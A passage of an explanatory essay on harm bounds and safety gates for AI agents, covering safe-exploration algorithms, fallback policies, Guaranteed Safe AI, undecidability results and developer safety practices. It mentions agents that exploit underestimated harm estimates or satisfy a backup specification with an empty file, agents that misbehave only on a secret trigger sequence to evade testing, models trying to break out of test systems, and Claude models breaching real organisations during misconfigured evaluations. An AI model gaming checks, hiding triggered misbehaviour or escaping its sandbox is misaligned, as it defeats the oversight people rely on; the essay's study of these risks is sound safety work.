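*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) requires a starting set of policies whose expected harm per episode is below a limit. For other policies, its algorithm computes the highest expected harm under any plausible world model. The pessimistic safe set contains the policies for which this worst-case estimate is below the limit, plus any policies so similar to them that the difference cannot push the harm over the limit. The algorithm runs the policy in this set whose outcome is most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, which lowers the worst-case estimates and lets more policies into the set. After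 a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches to earning reward.

The safety theorem assumes that the true dynamics have a known bound on their RKHS norm and that the noise is Gaussian. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode, including the first, then uses a policy that meets the safety limit. The program eventually comes within ε of the best reward among the policies it can reach safely. Leaving aside terms that grow with the data, halving ε multiplies the number of episodes needed by four, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 64. The program may therefore run for a very long time before its reward is guaranteed to be that close to the best.

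ActSafe with Gaussian processes caused no harm in ten episodes on either of two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that used only the average prediction caused harm but earned more reward afterwards. For camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks. On three Safety-Gym tasks, it exceeded the limit far less than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. But it first needed 200,000 steps in which harm carried no penalty, because a network with random weights cannot predict which policies are safe. On a real system, those steps would need supervision.

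A single safe policy can take the place of the starting set. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which uses a prior policy from a simulator or old data as its fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if the prior policy takes over afterwards. If the sum reaches the limit, the prior policy takes over at once. Suppose the limit is 25, a robot has already caused harm of 12, and there is no discounting. An action with an estimate of 10 is allowed because the total is 22, but an estimate of 14 would bring the total to 26 and trigger the fallback.

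The agent learns in simulated episodes that end wherever the prior policy would take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there, so the agent learns to avoid refusals when it can do better on its own. This reduces the reward lost to caution, but it also rewards the agent for finding actions whose harm the program underestimates. The proof excludes such actions by assuming error bars that hold everywhere at once. It also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy causes no more future harm than the best permitted policy. This second assumption is strong because the agent may hand over control in states that the prior policy would never have entered.

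Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ and that the average shortfall in reward tends to zero. Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too slow, so they instead add a penalty for uncertainty at every step. The caution in the theoretical penalty also accumulates. With γ at 0.99, four state variables, a confidence multiplier of 2 and a maximum harm of 1 per step, an uncertainty of 1% of the noise level adds about 6 per step. The total penalty could reach 594, although the true total harm can't exceed 100.

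The experiments used neural-network ensembles, which lack proven error bars. On five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the prior policy had learned, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER stayed within the limit on average and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward.

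ActSafe and SOOPER both learn in episodes and return the system to a starting position after each one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for these resets. The system must start in a known safe set, in which a known controller can keep it indefinitely under every plausible model. It must also be able to get from any point in the set to any other. Each plan must obey the constraints and end in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state where the predictions are uncertain. The real system then either follows that path and collects data from the uncertain state, or departs from it, which shows where the model was wrong.

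Prajapat and colleagues prove that, given bounded noise and a known limit on the RKHS norm, the system obeys its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Exploration ends after a finite number of plans, which grows roughly as one over the square of the allowed error. Their algorithm, SageDynX, can stop exploring sooner if the reward guaranteed by its best safe plan is close to the most that any plausible model would allow. They demonstrate it on car racing and drone navigation.

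Even unlimited exploration may miss the best policy. A car might be able to stop before a ditch or jump over it at high speed, but crash at any speed in between. If the program begins with policies that stop, it can't reach the safe jump through small safe changes. So Prajapat and colleagues claim only to find safe policies connected to the starting ones. Software agents face this problem more often. Reading a file teaches an agent almost nothing about deleting it, and the agent can't learn whether a backup is the last copy by trying a slightly smaller deletion.

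### When the fallback does harm

A gate that always stops the system has a harm bound of zero only if stopping is harmless. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers without service, and a robot that stops mid-stride may fall. Suppose a gate has a threshold of 0.01, and the fallback it uses when it refuses an action has an expected harm of 0.05. Refusing an action with an expected harm of 0.02 then raises the expected harm to 0.05. If the gate refuses 30% of proposals, the average harm per proposal can reach 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.022, more than twice the threshold.

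Many guarantees assume that the fallback is safe. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT always works, and Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline causes no loss. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) proves that its limit on violations holds for exchangeable data if the fallback never causes a violation. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) reserves the term "backup policy" for policies guaranteed to return the system to a known safe set. It treats any other fallback as a candidate, and the program has to check where that fallback takes the system.

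The choice of fallback also affects how many tasks get done. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four fallbacks under the same safety rules. Holding still reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. Two methods that changed the robot's planned movement as little as possible raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 points, probably because they kept the robot close to the edge of the safe region.

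Refusing a change leaves the current situation in place, which may be unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies this for programs that language models repeatedly rewrite. In 14 of 432 sets of proposed rewrites, a rule that kept the current program whenever no proposal passed the tests left an unsafe program running. A rule that returned to the original program instead never left an unsafe one running.

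A fallback that can do harm needs its own harm bound. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned check of this kind for a humanoid robot's emergency stop. One network estimates the probability that the robot can come to a stable stand, and another estimates a reachability value from its height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable over several recent readings. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which softens the fall.

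In simulation, the stop succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements. The check approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If these figures all describe the same starting states, the check's caution also led it to reject about a third of the stops that would have worked. In a separate test, the highest reachability value before the stop was a good guide to the risk of failure. Stops failed in 9 of 510 trials with a value of at most 0.6, and in all 30 trials with a value above 1.

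Designers can also order several fallbacks by what each gives up. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a humanoid doing acrobatics completes the manoeuvre if it can, abandons it but stays upright if it can't, and otherwise falls in a way that limits the damage. It keeps checking after abandoning the manoeuvre, so it can still switch to the protective fall. For city services, *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes fallbacks that cut power to districts in rotation but exempt clinics and elevators. No other fallback can take over from the last one, so before the system starts, the designer has to establish how much harm that fallback can do.

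## Can such bounds be had for general-purpose AI agents?

Most of the agents in the experiments had a handful of tools, navigated a maze or controlled a robot arm. A general-purpose agent can also write and run programs, email people and spend money, so the harm it causes may depend on how a technician, a customer or a court reacts. Some researchers believe developers could still obtain a harm bound for such an agent. Others doubt that anyone can build the world model this would need.

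### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the hopeful view. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect everything that matters for safety.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
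- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the deleted backup example, the world model would include every copy of the database and every scheduled job. The specification might require that the probability of losing the last copy within a year stays below one in a million. The gate would allow the deletion only if the verifier could prove that it met this requirement. Nobody would have to understand how the agent works inside, because the proof concerns its outputs.

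Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | Level 1: a trained black-box simulator | Level 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | Level 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Level 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
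| Verifier (levels 0–10) | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

By this ranking, LAMBDA and CERL have a level 1 world model. Baheri and Wei's shield for tool-using agents has roughly a level 9 verifier, because its bound is sound relative to its model. But its specification is only level 3, covering the few kinds of harm that an engineer wrote down.

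The definition also allows an estimate that becomes a correct upper bound only as computing time grows without limit. That guarantee is too weak for a gate, which has to allow or block an action at a particular moment, when the estimate may still be too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. However, civil engineers could check that theory against many similar bridges, while a general-purpose agent meets situations that have no close precedent.

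### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Bengio, a co-author of that paper, proposed Scientist AI, in which a predictor with no goals of its own estimates the risk of an agent's actions. He founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop the idea. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the approach based on world models and proofs.

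In his earlier proposal for a guardrail, Bengio argues that more computing power could make such a predictor safer. If a neural network approximates the Bayesian posterior, more computing power brings it closer to the exact posterior without new data. But this reduces only the network's approximation error, so it doesn't help if every theory omits the disk wipe.

A complete theory of an agent's surroundings would also be too large to search each time the agent acts. Bengio suggests using partial explanations instead, like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a defender of their agenda gives an example of useful partial knowledge. People can be almost certain that a randomly chosen building has a door and a roof, even though they can't guess its floor plan.

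Partial stories are more useful for refusing an action than for allowing it. One plausible story, in which a job wipes the disk before anyone makes a new copy, is enough to block the deletion. To allow the deletion, the gate needs an upper bound on the combined probability of all stories that end in data loss, including those nobody has thought of.

A critic in the same discussion doubts that Bayesian methods add much to an ordinary ensemble. If the prior favours whatever neural networks tend to learn, the posterior will contain the same misleading patterns as the ensemble. The critic also questions how an agent could ever do anything if its gate had to satisfy a million models. The defender answers that a Bayesian method might need far less computing than a very large ensemble and be easier to prove things about, but concedes that this is speculation until somebody presents a concrete algorithm.

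The critic worries more about a predictor that contains information that an action is harmful but doesn't reveal it in its output. The defender suggests training a network to directly predict the quantities that define harm. Its answer would be easy to read, though the defender admits that people might not trust it very much.

### Modelling people and institutions

The critic thinks that a hand-built, interpretable world model as capable as the AI itself is "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. If the agent proposes to run a program it has written, for example, the world model must tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole. A model that can do this is probably almost as capable as the agent, and without one a cautious gate will never let the agent run any code. Extra caution doesn't help if the gate can't use the model to tell safe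 cases from dangerous ones, as in the maze experiment.

The defender replies that the model has to predict only the quantities in the specification. For example, engineers can prove that a cryptographic protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. The critic answers that existing tools already handle such cases, and that other quantities, such as whether anyone gets hurt, can depend on almost anything. The defender then offers an intermediate case, a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is dangerous to swallow. It would have to represent cells in great detail but could leave out the economy. The prospects for such bounds therefore depend largely on how many useful specifications involve only a small part of the world.

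Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model can be both accurate and interpretable when the specification involves people, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. They propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them. This works when people can do little damage. For example, a designer can prove that a lock stays shut whatever wrong code a visitor types.

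The method works less well for an agent that emails a technician to ask which backups are obsolete. If the model allows the technician to respond in any way, one possible response is to delete everything, so the harm bound for sending the email is 1. To get a useful bound, the designer has to exclude such responses, which requires the knowledge of people that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

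Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is to account for the model's own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong at any one step has a known limit, the verifier can weaken its guarantee to allow for such errors, but nobody knows how to establish that limit for a world with people in it. As in the simulation lemma, the allowance grows with the number of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This keeps the allowance small for each proof, although the risks of successive periods still add up.

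Their second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the results, so adequate world models must be possible. This shows at most that such a system contains an adequate model, which people might still be unable to read or trust. The argument also covers only harm that takes skill to cause, and an agent that predicts poorly can still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong backup.

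They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over an informal argument because regulators and outside experts can dispute explicit assumptions, although those assumptions can still be false.

### Defining harm

A verifier also needs a formal definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues concede is harder to write for more general systems. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

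Designers often replace harm with something easier to measure. In the server example, the specification might require that at least one backup file always exists. The agent could meet this requirement by creating an empty file with the right name. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, so a specification for such a system has to be very accurate.

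Bengio suggests writing the rule in ordinary language and having a network learn a probability distribution over its formal meanings. For example, "Do not disclose customer data" might cover only exact records, or it might also cover totals from which somebody could work out a record. A gate that uses the strictest plausible reading would be cautious about meaning in the same way as it is about facts, so it would block more actions that are harmless.

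AI systems could also help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate definitions conflict so that people can decide which is right. Safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. A collision is simple to define for a self-driving car, even though nobody can formally define what it means for the car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

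### Narrow domains, interfaces and AI-written proofs

Supporters of the agenda expect to start with narrower systems than an agent that can do everything. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. They note that much work remains even here for programs of realistic complexity.

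Two of their examples from biology show how quickly the difficulty grows. A DNA synthesiser that provably will not make certain known pathogens needs little more than a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to check new sequences against it, but a system that must detect every sequence that could be used to cause harm needs a model of how molecular structure leads to disease.

The list of forbidden sequences is a bound on an interface, which limits what a system can do but not what follows in the outside world. Other such bounds would keep the AI from ever copying itself to an external computer, or from communicating outside a given channel. For the server agent, a developer could prove that no command it issues can delete a file in the backup folder. The backup would then be safe from the agent's commands even if nobody knew about the scheduled wipe. But the proof wouldn't cover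 harm through permitted channels, such as a persuasive email that leads the technician to delete the backup.

Interface proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. They propose building systems from simple components, each with its own proof and a way of revealing tampering.

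They expect AI to do most of the work of finding proofs. Checking a finished proof is far easier than finding it, and a checking program may need only a few hundred lines of code, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof. They would train this AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the world and has little opportunity to seek power in it.

This is a good answer to the objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but it helps less with the world model. An AI that writes a model of a company's servers or of human biology has to know about them, so its developers can't keep it ignorant of the world. A proof checker also doesn't test whether the premises are true, so it would approve a valid proof that wrongly assumes the servers have no scheduled wipe. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want human experts to audit the model. The critic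 adds that if a detailed simulation is too slow to run on many inputs, proving anything about its predictions will probably be even harder.

### What undecidability rules out

Even with a perfect world model, no program could predict the behaviour of every other program. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this to corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. If an attacker may have changed an agent arbitrarily, no program can decide, for every such agent and every environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

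The proof uses the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. For any P, one can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else while P is running, and commits a forbidden act if P stops. This agent commits the act if and only if P stops, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem.

A harm bound may err on the side of caution, so it doesn't have to be a perfect checker. A bound of 1 on the probability of harm, for example, is always valid. But the proof limits how tight the bounds can be. Suppose a program computed a valid bound for every agent, and one below 1 for every harmless agent. For Nayebi's agents, the bound would be below 1 exactly when P never stops, so the program would again solve the halting problem. Any method that covers all agents must therefore give some harmless ones a vacuous bound of 1. A gate would refuse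 those agents, which matters only if somebody needs to use them.

The obstacle disappears if the bound covers a fixed number of steps, since a program can then work through every step in the model. Discounting has the same effect for a one-off harm. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the program can compute the first 458 steps and add 0.01 to cover any later harm.

Nayebi states that such finite-horizon checks are feasible in randomised polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. The check can also keep a company's model and its users' data private. However, the check must establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero, and simulated runs without a violation can show only that violations are rare. For example, an agent might flip 100 coins and misbehave only on one secret sequence, and no feasible number of runs would expose it.

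Baheri and Wei's shield avoids the halting problem in another way, by bounding the worst permitted behaviour in a finite model instead of analysing the agent. A shield restricts only what an agent may do, so it doesn't require people to restrict the kinds of agent they build, which Nayebi thinks they are unlikely to do. All these results, negative and positive, assume that the environment is a known program. No such program exists for a general-purpose agent's environment, and its absence is a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

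Nayebi also proposes a design for agents that nobody has tampered with. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. A theorem bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during a run, even if the agent has learned the goals imperfectly.

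The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weight of the goals. One of these margins is at most the weight of the fourth goal, which is less than a quarter of the combined weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An outcome two steps ahead then counts for less than 1.3% of an immediate one. So the theorem as stated doesn't cover agents that plan many steps ahead.

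### What developers do

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases, which other industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A harm bound could be part of such an argument, but so could test results and expert judgement.

OpenAI's published rules rely on judgement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the release of a model with high capability in a dangerous field such as cyberattacks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Reviewers evaluate whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and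 access. They could use a harm bound to help answer that question, but OpenAI does not describe the decision as comparing a computed bound with a threshold.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement-learning training. They do not cover a model's later use. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, says several senior managers would review each case and could each veto the training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz isn't sure the plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be far better than current practice.

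These reviews determine whether a whole training run or release may go ahead. OpenAI used a similarly coarse gate in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring for single actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Such an alert can limit the damage from a long attack, but an agent can delete a backup in seconds, so a gate has to check actions before they happen.

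OpenAI also limits what its models can reach, which is close to bounding an interface. It now considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test systems. If they fail, the result gives a bound only for attackers like those tested.

Any bound that relies on such a barrier is also valid only if the barrier is in place. It was missing in one case that Infosecurity Magazine links to. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A harm bound based on the assumption that every target in those evaluations was simulated would have rated the attacks harmless, however high its stated confidence.
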